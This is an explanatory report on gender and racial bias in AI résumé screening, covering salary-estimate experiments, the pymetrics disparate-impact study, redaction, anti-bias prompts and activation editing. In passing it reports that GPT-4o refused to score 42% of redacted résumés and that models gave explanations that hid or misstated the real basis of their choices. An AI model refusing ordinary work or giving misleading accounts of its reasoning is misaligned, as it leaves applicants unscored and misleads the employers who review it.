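Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, but the versions differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive phrases. For example, a man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager".

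Five models then estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences. Each model did this in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior human resources expert with fairness training.

The male versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The gap appeared within every racial group and persisted when the researchers analysed the data in 48 ways. It averaged $899 a year when GPT-4o-mini acted as a regular recruiter. Differences between racial groups were less consistent across models.

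#### Splitting the salary gap

The salary gap could come from the name or from the descriptive phrases. To separate them, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and added two mixed versions, one with a man's name and the phrases written for women, the other with a woman's name and the phrases written for men. These invented salaries show how the comparison works:

| | Female-coded phrases | Male-coded phrases |
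|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, title and pronouns | $70,000 | $70,600 |
| Man's name, title and pronouns | $70,400 | $71,000 |

The original versions differ by $1,000 ($71,000 versus $70,000). Changing only the name, title and pronouns adds $400, or 40% of the gap, and changing only the phrases adds $600.

In the real experiment, a man's name on the name line raised the estimate in three of four models in the regular recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role. Where this effect was statistically detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the phrases accounted for the rest.

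The part of the difference in salary estimates that comes from the name is the same problem the paired-résumé audits found, and grounding cannot correct it, because a salary estimate is not a fact in the résumé. The part that comes from the phrases is harder to classify. Some, such as "technical lead", may be relevant to pay, but it is hard to see why "empathetic" should reduce it.

#### Where the wording of the recommendations came from

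The models' recommendations described the female versions with more adjectives about warmth and fewer about agency (assertiveness). This could reflect stereotyping, or the models may have just repeated the adjectives they were given, since the female versions already contained warmer ones.

Correcting for the profiles' wording by deleting from each recommendation any adjective in that candidate's own profile would create a gap between men and women even if the model had treated everyone alike. The researchers had added "strong" only to men's profiles, so the correction would delete the word from men's recommendations and leave it in women's.

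Keita and colleagues instead took every adjective that appeared in only one of a pair's two profiles and deleted it from both recommendations. To test this correction, they replaced every woman's recommendation with a copy of the matching man's, and the corrected difference was exactly zero, as it should be.

The differences in warmth and agency shrank sharply when the supplied words were removed. Changing only the name line rarely had a significant effect on either. Most of the apparent stereotyping came from repeating what the profile contained.

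Grounding would not prevent this and might encourage it. If Maria's résumé calls her "empathetic" and Mark's calls him "decisive", a model that repeats those words is accurate. A recruiter who reads only the recommendations will still see a warm candidate and a forceful one, even though both have six years in accounts. A model that learned to copy more of its source, like the one Pham and colleagues trained, would probably preserve more of these words.

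The researchers chose phrases that fit stereotypes, so real candidates' résumés probably differ less. But men and women do describe themselves somewhat differently, and a faithful summary will keep some of that difference. An employer could reduce it by having the model report only jobs, dates and results.

The models are old, so the salary gaps may not apply to current ones. The lesson about repetition is less likely to become outdated, because a model that summarises a document has to reuse some of its words.

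### Summaries and AI-written résumés

Summarizing a résumé is the everyday task closest to a test of grounding, since the résumé contains everything the model needs. Researchers have studied summaries less than scores. Keita and colleagues cite two studies, by Seshadri and colleagues (2025) and Nghiem and colleagues (2026). Seshadri and colleagues changed the name on a résumé or added background activities, then examined the summaries and the results of a model's search for suitable résumés. They found that edits unrelated to demographics changed the results.

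Suppose a model's summary leaves out Maria's role as treasurer but includes Mark's. The difference in names may be the cause, or the model may be so sensitive to small changes in its input that moving a comma would have had the same effect. To find out which, a researcher also has to make trivial edits and measure how much the summaries change.

Screening tools may also favor text because an AI wrote it. When Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, despite missing obvious information. The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026) also reports signs of this preference.

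If the preference is common, a grounded writing tool could raise a candidate's score without adding any facts. It would also put candidates who write their own résumés at a disadvantage. This would become disparate impact if one group used the tools less often or had access only to worse ones.

Some candidates may have a reason to avoid AI writing tools. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers read a résumé under the name Emily or James, knowing that AI had helped to write it. They were 22% more likely to question whether they could trust Emily, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One wrote that Emily could not even write a CV herself, while another said that James "just needed a bit of help putting it together." Women who expected that reaction might use AI less, and then lose out where an AI system screens résumés first and rates AI-written text higher.

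### Which studies limited the model to supplied facts?

None of the three large experiments restricted the model's output to supplied facts. Takano tested such restrictions, as did Indukuri and Agrawal, but they did not compare candidates by sex or race.

| Study | Facts supplied | Limit on adding facts | Compared groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leininger and colleagues | Questionnaire answers without employers or dates | None, and the prompt asked for realistic assumptions | Yes |
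| *Automating inequality?* | Varied, with more career detail in some tests | More detail left less to invent | Yes |
| Keita and colleagues | Full résumé | None for salaries, which are estimates | Yes |
| Takano | Full résumé and job description | Strict factual rules in one condition | No |
| Indukuri and Agrawal | Full résumé | Instructions and automated checks | No |

The evidence indicates that grounding rules can greatly reduce invented details, and that models can treat men and women differently when their professional records are the same. None of these studies measured how much of that difference remains once a grounding rule has reduced invented details.

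### What a clean test would look like

A clean test would change the name and the grounding rule independently, so that researchers could see whether the rule reduces the gap between groups. It could work like this:

1. Collect complete, real résumés and list every true claim in each. The model then has few gaps to fill, and a checker has a full record to compare with the output.
2. Make three versions of each résumé, with a man's name, a woman's name and no name. Keep every other word the same.
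3. Have the same model summarise each version with and without a grounding rule.
4. Check every sentence in the grounded summaries and correct any unsupported ones. Discarding the faulty summaries instead could hide a problem if the model made more errors for one group.
5. Remove the names from the summaries and have a separate model or a recruiter score them.
6. Run some prompts again without changes, and others after trivial edits, to measure the ordinary variation.

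The main result would be a simple subtraction:

effect of grounding = gap between groups without the rule − gap between groups with it

If summaries written for men score 4 points higher without the rule and 1.5 points higher with it, the rule has removed 2.5 points of the gap. The remaining 1.5 points must come from which facts the model chose, how it ordered them or how it worded them, because the researchers have corrected all the invented facts.

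Researchers could then look for the cause by counting how often each fact appears. If 70% of the grounded summaries for women mention a career gap and 55% of those for men do, the model is selecting facts differently by sex. A support check would miss this because every mention is true.

The test would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many résumés:

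number of résumés = 7.84 × (standard deviation of the differences within pairs ÷ gap to detect)²

If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points and the researchers want to detect a gap of 1 point, they need 7.84 × 100 = 784 résumés. Measuring the effect of grounding takes about twice as many, because it compares two gaps, each with its own random error. Given the PNAS results, they would also need enough résumés to analyse male-dominated and female-dominated occupations separately.

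Identical résumés would show only how a name affects the model's output. To find out what happens to real applicants, researchers would also need to test résumés that men and women had written themselves, matched on experience and qualifications. They could compare the gap between men's and women's scores on the original résumés with the gap on the grounded summaries. If the gap were wider for the summaries, the model would be adding to the differences in the candidates' own writing, even though every sentence it wrote was true.

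## What happened when a deployed tool judged applicants only on games they played?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers wrote or altered the applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses a commercial tool's recommendations about real applicants. The vendor, pymetrics, scores people on how they play a set of online games, and its models receive no résumé, name, sex, race or age.

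The study is a hard test of the idea that restricting a model to what applicants supply prevents discrimination. If Maria Lopez had applied through pymetrics, the model would not have received her name, career gap or rowing club. The company also tried to remove disparate impact from every model before using it. Still, about a tenth of the positions the researchers could test had a disparate impact on Black applicants.

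### How the tool scored people

The data covers 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a role, pymetrics collected gameplay data from at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role, who played the same games. It then trained the model to distinguish their gameplay from that of random people in its database, so applicants who played more like the staff scored higher.

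Pymetrics scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, because positions attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at those it had not recommended.

A given model assigns the same score to the same gameplay, whatever the player's race, so a paired audit that changed only the applicant's name would find no difference. To detect bias in a tool like this, researchers have to compare selection rates across groups of real applicants.

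### The vendor's checks before launch

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics tried to prevent disparate impact. The company tested each new model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each demographic group. If any demographic group's impact ratio was too low, pymetrics looked for a different combination of game measurements. If no combination was both fair and accurate enough, it did not launch the model.

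Wilson and colleagues audited this process in summer 2020, and pymetrics passed. The auditors corrupted the training data but could not get a biased model past the checks. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, although the auditors kept final control of the text.

The audit covered only the checks before launch. The auditors pointed out that the bias group used in these checks consisted of people who had applied to earlier clients, and they might play differently from the applicants for a new job. A model could then pass the check and still have a disparate impact in use. pymetrics told the auditors that it retested models after launch and replaced any that failed, but the auditors did not examine that process.

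### The pooled result

Bommasani and colleagues first combined all the applications from people who had stated their race. The tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants.

impact ratio for Black applicants = 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90

This is well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The company's researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion from aggregate figures. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit for New York City's law on automated hiring tools, also reports ratios above the threshold, at 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants in 2022. pymetrics did the calculations and BABL AI reviewed them. BABL AI gave the tool an overall "pass" but stated that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

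### The result for each position

The researchers then tested each position separately, which is how they read the US guidelines. They counted a position as having a disparate impact on a group only if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the gap between its selection rate and that of the most-selected group had to be statistically significant. They measured significance like this:

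*z* = gap in selection rates ÷ √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p* is the selection rate for the two groups combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A *z* of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a tool recommends 18 of 40 Black applicants (45%) and 24 of 40 white applicants (60%). The impact ratio is 0.75, but *z* is only 1.34, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 400 applicants in each group and the same rates, *z* is 4.25 and the position would count.

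Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter standard designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test, the number with a disparate impact on Black applicants fell from 136 to 82.

| After correction | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
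| Tested positions with a disparate impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| People in the group who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) |
| Extra recommendations if selection rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to affected positions. If recommendation rates had been equal, the tool would have recommended 11,513 more of those applications (last row), so the average gap at those positions was about 29 percentage points.

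Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. Hispanic applicants sent roughly 133,000 applications, not far below the roughly 155,000 from Black applicants, but only 6 positions had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. Four had a disparate impact on white applicants. Disparate impact on Black applicants also varied by occupation, occurring in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions but only 2 of 64 sales positions.

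Sex alone made much less difference, with 17 positions having a disparate impact on women and one on men. The disparities looked wider when race and sex were considered together, with about 44% of Black women's applications going to positions that had a disparate impact on Black women. Part of that increase may come from the method, because dividing applicants into more groups makes it more likely that one group has an unusually high selection rate that the others fall short of.

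### Why pooling hides the disparity

The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, suggests that opposite biases in different jobs can cancel out, as they did in some of the name audits.

Cancellation probably played only a small part here, since so few positions had a disparate impact on white applicants. Large gaps at some positions can also disappear from the average simply because most applications go elsewhere. These invented figures are close to the real ones:

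| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with equal rates | 450 of 750 (60%) | 450 of 750 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Affected positions | 75 of 250 (30%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 0.50 |
| All positions pooled | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.875 |

A Black applicant to one of the affected positions is half as likely as a white applicant to be recommended, yet the vendor's overall ratio passes. Equal rates at other positions do not help the 250 people who applied to the affected ones.

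Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the problem. Groups' average ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The researchers could test at most ten positions there for each group.

### Applications, applicants and positions

Several accounts mix up two of the study's percentages. Stanford HAI's summary and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) both state that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the tool was biased against them. But 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%. The share of applicants is higher because someone who applies for three jobs counts as affected even if only one of them has a disparate impact.

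The headline of *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes the same mistake, although the article gives both figures correctly, as does HR Dive. Neither figure is the share of people the tool wrongly rejected. The tool recommended many Black applicants to the affected positions, and many of those it did not recommend would have missed out even if recommendation rates had been equal.

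Two figures of about 40,000 are easy to confuse. Black applicants sent nearly 40,000 applications to affected positions, and equal selection rates would have produced about 40,000 more recommendations for Black and Asian applicants combined.

### What might have caused it

Nobody knows why these models had a disparate impact. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that some behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures tolerance for risk by having players pop balloons, and Bana points out that risk may look very different to someone living in poverty. The models may also have been trained on employees mostly from one group, but the data did not include the employees' race.

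The earlier audit provides some support for the proxy explanation. Wilson and colleagues had full data for one client project, and they compared groups' scores on the game measurements in it. Depending on the statistical test, 18% to 33% of the comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference, as did 30% to 47% of those between men and women. Gameplay therefore carried some information about race and gender, even though the models never received either.

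The effect of those differences would depend on the job. If one group takes fewer risks on average in the balloon game, a model trained on cautious accountants could favor its members, while a model trained on bold traders could reject more of them. This could explain why the gaps varied between positions, but the researchers did not test which games produced them.

### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use the same vendor, one applicant can fail with all of them. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, the tool recommended 10% for none of them. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%:

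0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 ≈ 0.03

Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate. People were still rejected from every position they applied to more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent, however many positions they applied to. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, although that was only about 20 people.

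One reason is that pymetrics stores gameplay and reuses it for up to 330 days, so if an applicant plays badly one day, every employer that uses the tool judges them on that result. Another is that 42 models served more than one employer, and an applicant who applies twice to the same model gets the same score both times.

To check whether any applicant would be rejected by every model, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people apply to only a few jobs, usually similar ones. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

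Some of this excess may reflect real differences between applicants, because a person poorly suited to one job may be poorly suited to similar ones. The researchers found no such excess in Kline and colleagues' field experiment with fictitious résumés, and suggest that it may be a feature of shared screening tools. However, Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so the experiment had no weak candidates for every employer to reject. It is therefore a poor guide to how often real applicants would be rejected everywhere without a shared vendor.

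Universal rejection is not discrimination in itself. It would have a disparate impact if it happened more often to one group than to others, but the researchers report the rates only for all applicants combined.

### The vendor's response

Harver, a hiring-software company, bought pymetrics in August 2022 (Harver, 2022). According to Lichtenberg, it did not respond to a request for comment on the study. In an earlier white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it proactively removed bias from each algorithm and frequently checked models in use. The study does not establish whether those checks flagged any of the 82 positions or whether the company replaced the models.

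pymetrics did give the researchers its data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that the results will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

### Limits of the evidence

Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, which left many positions with too little data to test. The researchers therefore think they undercounted the affected positions and people. That is likely, but if the people who stated their race played differently from those who did not, the impact ratios could be too high or too low.

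The models that Wilson and colleagues audited were also much simpler than LLMs. They used 64 measurements of gameplay, while an LLM processes whole documents and uses associations from its training. The data ends in 2022, so it does not show how the product performs now. The four-fifths rule applies only in the United States, and many applicants lived elsewhere.

Bommasani and colleagues did not compare the models with recruiters judging the same applicants, so the games could have been more or less biased than the screening they replaced. The data therefore do not establish the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that these tools "increase racial bias".

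The researchers also could not measure whether high scorers did their jobs better. Some of the 82 models may have relied on traits that matter for the work, while others may have rejected Black applicants more often with no benefit to the employer. Bana recommends that employers let a random sample of applicants past the screen, whatever their scores, and see how they do.

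## Do redaction, instructions or changes to the model work better?

Redaction and changes inside the model can remove differences in treatment that remain when the AI is restricted to user-supplied facts. Instructions not to discriminate often fail. None of the three stops a tool from lowering the score of every applicant with a career gap, so an employer also has to choose job-related criteria and check who passes. Most employers say they use human review, but it protects against discrimination less than it might seem to.

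| Safeguard | What it changes | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The details that the model or recruiter receives | Proxies in the rest of the application |
| Instructions | What the prompt tells the model to ignore | The model's reaction to those details |
| Changes inside the model | How the model represents sex or race | Penalties that don't depend on inferring either |
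| Criteria and outcome tests | What earns points, and which version of the tool the employer uses | Gaps in groups too small to test |
| Human review | Who makes the final decision | Bias that the reviewer absorbs from the AI |

### Redaction in human hiring

Redaction stops a reader from treating candidates differently because of a name or a photo. This protects candidates from a reader who would have marked them down, but it also removes their advantage with a reader who would have favored them. In a French trial, the loss of that advantage had the larger effect.

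A 2006 French law required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the regulations to enforce it. In 2009 the state employment agency, Pôle Emploi, began a voluntary trial. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated the trial as a randomised experiment in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*.

J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that about 1,000 firms took part, 62% of those the agency invited. Agency staff picked applicants whose skills matched each vacancy. For a random selection of vacancies, they removed applicants' names, addresses, sex, nationality, photos, ages, marital status and number of children from the résumés. Firms received ordinary résumés for the other vacancies. The researchers counted candidates as minorities if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or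 lived in a deprived neighborhood.

Minority candidates were interviewed less often than other candidates, and anonymizing résumés widened the gap from 2.4 percentage points to about 13. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Firms held about as many interviews as before, so anonymity changed who got them.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that firms chose whether to join, and those that joined were already more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than those that declined. Anonymity prevented them from continuing to do so. The second is that anonymity removed the context for other information on the résumé. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, minority applicants in the trial had more gaps in their work histories, and firms that valued minority candidates seemed more willing to overlook them. Anonymous résumés still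 showed these gaps but hid the applicant's minority status, so recruiters no longer had that reason to excuse them.

Maria Lopez could have the same problem. A recruiter who knows she has children may assume she spent her three-year gap raising them. On a redacted résumé, the gap could look like three years of failing to find work.

France abandoned the policy in 2015. The trial does not show that compulsory anonymity would hurt minority candidates, because the firms that declined to join may have discriminated more, and anonymity might have helped their minority applicants. But a biased employer could still discriminate at the interview, as IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* points out.

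### Redaction for language models

The effect of redaction on an LLM also depends on whom the model favors. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, tested 20 models in 12 scenarios. In each, the models chose whether a man or a woman should get something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Each document appeared under both a man's and a woman's name. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the document had a separate gender field and 54.1% when it had only the name. Removing the field cut the gap between women and men from 12.8 percentage points to 8.2.

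In a similar test of ethnicity, removing the field eliminated a very small disadvantage for white candidates, even though the names remained. None of the scenarios was résumé screening, and LLMs wrote all the documents, so the exact figures may not apply to hiring.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing candidates' names. They converted 60 US résumés to the standard Japanese format, and five models scored them from 1 to 10 under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of this difference in the four models the researchers could analyse.

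The design almost guaranteed that result, because the two versions differed only in the name. The test confirms that the name caused the gap, but real résumés contain other cues. For example, Tan and colleagues found that models could infer ethnicity and sex from languages and hobbies.

The standard prompt in the Japanese study also included something close to a grounding rule. It told the models to base their scores on specific information in the profile and to add nothing that the profile did not state. Women still scored higher. The rule may have reduced the gap, but Hoffstedde and colleagues did not run the test without it.

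In the same study, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, which had a placeholder instead of a name. An employer that didn't notice the refusals would have no score for about two in five applicants.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, researchers at Eightfold gave nine LLMs about 10,000 real, redacted applications, along with job-related criteria and an instruction not to judge protected traits. They counted an applicant as selected if the score reached the model's median. With eight of the nine models, at least one racial group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The groups may have differed in their qualifications, so this does not prove that the models treated equally qualified people differently. But an employer that used all three controls could still have fallen below the threshold.

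### Instructions not to discriminate

An instruction costs a vendor almost nothing to add and can be used with any model, including one the vendor can use only through another company's interface. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, which could easily be chance. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

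In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions can work in a simple test but fail in a more realistic one. They took real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal treatment. With nothing else in the prompt, the racial gaps were about two percentage points or less.

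The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from the company's careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

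Mistral Small accepted about 40% of candidates in the realistic setting. If an 11-point gap meant it accepted 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white candidates, the impact ratio for white candidates would be 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold.

It is unclear why the company details had this effect. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity on Meta's page, but the gaps persisted when they deleted it. The models' greater selectivity may be part of the explanation. The four open models accepted 40% to 83% of candidates in the realistic setting, compared with 86% to 95% in the simple one, which left little room for a gap.

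Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for a rationale was not a reliable fix.

A recruiter who read the models' reasons would have seen no sign of bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the name or pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. One of these résumés described a long military IT career. The model accepted it under the name Tamika Williams, citing transferable core skills, but rejected it under the name Todd Baker, partly citing experience that was mostly in government and the military. A support check would find little wrong with either explanation, because the model drew opposite conclusions from the same facts.

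The prompts had no detailed job descriptions, and the models are now more than a year old, so current tools may behave differently. A vendor still can't assume an instruction that works in one client's prompt will work in another's.

### Editing the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to neutralise race and sex inside the model. As an LLM reads, each of its layers turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Traits such as sex often correspond to a direction in these numbers, so that texts about men tend to lie further along it than texts about women. The method has four steps:

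1. Run texts about men and texts about women through the model, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction. Divide each number by how much it normally varies, then scale the result to a length of 1.
3. Find where each group's average lies along the direction, and take the midpoint.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to that midpoint and leave everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

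The last step is a subtraction:

edited activations = activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about women average 2 along the direction for sex and texts about men average 6, so the midpoint is 4. If Maria's résumé is at 2.5 and Mark's is at 5.8, the edit moves both to 4. The model still receives their names, but it can no longer use this direction to distinguish a woman's résumé from a man's. The researchers made the same kind of edit for race and applied both at every layer.

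They found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés. It usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. The table shows how the edit affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates each model accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | Change in MMLU score, in points | Accepted before the edit | Accepted after the edit |
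|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that probably can't explain all of Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. Raising the acceptance rate for white candidates to match the rate for Black candidates would increase the average by only half the gap, or 6 points for a gap of 12. The edit may also have made the model less demanding. A general-knowledge test doesn't measure whether an edited model still picks the best candidates, so an employer would have to check that separately.

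The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an employer or vendor has if it runs an open model itself. Only the developer can edit a closed model this way.

#### Can the edit reach proxies?

Editing the model can reduce bias from some indirect signs of race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. Editing the models' internal direction for race greatly reduced the gap, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find that direction. The models had probably been treating the college as a sign of race, not just preferring some colleges to others.

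The edit should therefore help when a model infers a trait from a proxy and then changes the score because of that trait. If a model infers from Maria's rowing club that she is a woman and changes her score, the edit could prevent the change. But if it deducts ten points from anyone with a three-year gap, the edit would probably leave the deduction in place, because the deduction doesn't depend on inferring sex. Each trait also needs its own direction, and the researchers did not test age or disability.

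A trait can also leave traces that no single direction captures. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a method for removing them. The researchers train new classifiers on the edited data to measure how much of the trait and how much useful information remain, because removing more of the trait can also remove useful information.

Examining a model's internal numbers can reveal bias that doesn't show in its answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that models can represent people from different demographic groups as having different levels of expertise even when tests of their answers detect no gap. Karvonen and Marks tried to use internal signals to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but got inconsistent results.

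### Choosing criteria and testing outcomes

An employer can avoid some proxies by deciding in advance what earns points. For a bookkeeper, it might award up to 50 points for a short accounts test, 30 for relevant experience and 20 for knowledge of accounting software, with a written standard for each. The LLM would find the evidence in the application and ordinary software would add up the points. Maria's rowing club would then have no effect on her score.

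Her career gap could still matter if the employer counted only the past five years of experience. One of the six job-related criteria in the prompt from *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* gives more weight to recent experience. This weighting may be reasonable in a field that changes quickly, but it also penalises people who have just returned from caring for a child.

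#### Checking that the tool measures what it should

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models follow a job's stated requirements. They wrote résumés that met every requirement in a real advertisement, then made stronger and weaker versions by adding or removing one to three qualifications. A valid tool should pick the stronger résumé and declare a tie if two candidates have the same qualifications.

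When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger one in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which LLM had written them. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 50% or 59%. With three differences, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 99%. Most models' mistakes were unnecessary ties rather than choices of the weaker candidate. On average, the models did worse on real résumés from Reddit.

When the candidates were equally qualified but differed in signs of race or sex, most models still picked a winner in more than 10% of pairs. Some models' explanations were false, such as citing better formatting when the formatting was similar. Checking explanations against the supplied facts might catch the false ones, but correcting them would not necessarily change the choice.

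This kind of test measures how well a tool agrees with the advertisement. If the advertisement asks for a degree that the job does not need, a tool can pass while rejecting good bookkeepers. To find out whether it does, an employer has to validate the tool against job performance. The employer could record each new bookkeeper's score, count the errors in their accounts a year later, and check whether people with higher scores made fewer errors, both overall and within each group. It would also need to hire some low scorers for comparison.

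#### Looking for an equally good tool with less impact

Two tools can be about equally accurate and still have very different effects on a group. An employer can search for a better option as follows:

1. List several versions of the tool, with different models, criteria, weights or cutoffs.
2. Measure how well each version predicts job performance, and discard those that are clearly worse.
3. Calculate the impact ratios for the rest.
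4. Choose the version with the least disparity and retest it on new applicants, because the best of many versions may owe part of its result to luck.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* shows how large the gains can be. Accuracy here is the probability that a model scores a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. Match Score is Eightfold's own product.

| Model | Accuracy | Lowest impact ratio by race | Lowest impact ratio by sex |
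|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.640 | 0.938 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.786 | 0.881 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.718 | 0.873 |
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 | 0.933 |

An employer who chose o4-mini over o3-mini would lose no accuracy and get a much better lowest racial ratio, but a slightly worse ratio by sex. The comparison with Match Score is less convincing because Eightfold ran the test itself. Eightfold also defined success as reaching an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, which reflects employers' past decisions rather than job performance, and it had trained Match Score on hiring data.

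Choosing between versions of a model is different from adding points to one group's scores, which US law restricts. But it doesn't guarantee fair results, since pymetrics searched for fairer models before launch and some still had a disparate impact on real applicants.

#### Why the tests need the data that redaction removes

An employer that deletes everyone's sex and race and keeps no other record of them can't calculate an impact ratio, because it can't count how many women or men passed. The Eightfold researchers could test redacted applications only because the candidates had stated their race or gender separately.

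An employer can hide demographic details from the screening tool and still monitor results by group if it keeps two files. The tool gets the redacted application, and an auditor gets a separate list of application numbers with each person's self-reported sex and race. Rozado also recommends combining these safeguards. The employer then has to protect the sensitive data, and the list will have gaps where people decline to answer, as about 60% of pymetrics applicants did when asked about race.

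### Human review

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they rejected applicants only after human review. This safeguard works only if reviewers notice and correct the AI's bias.

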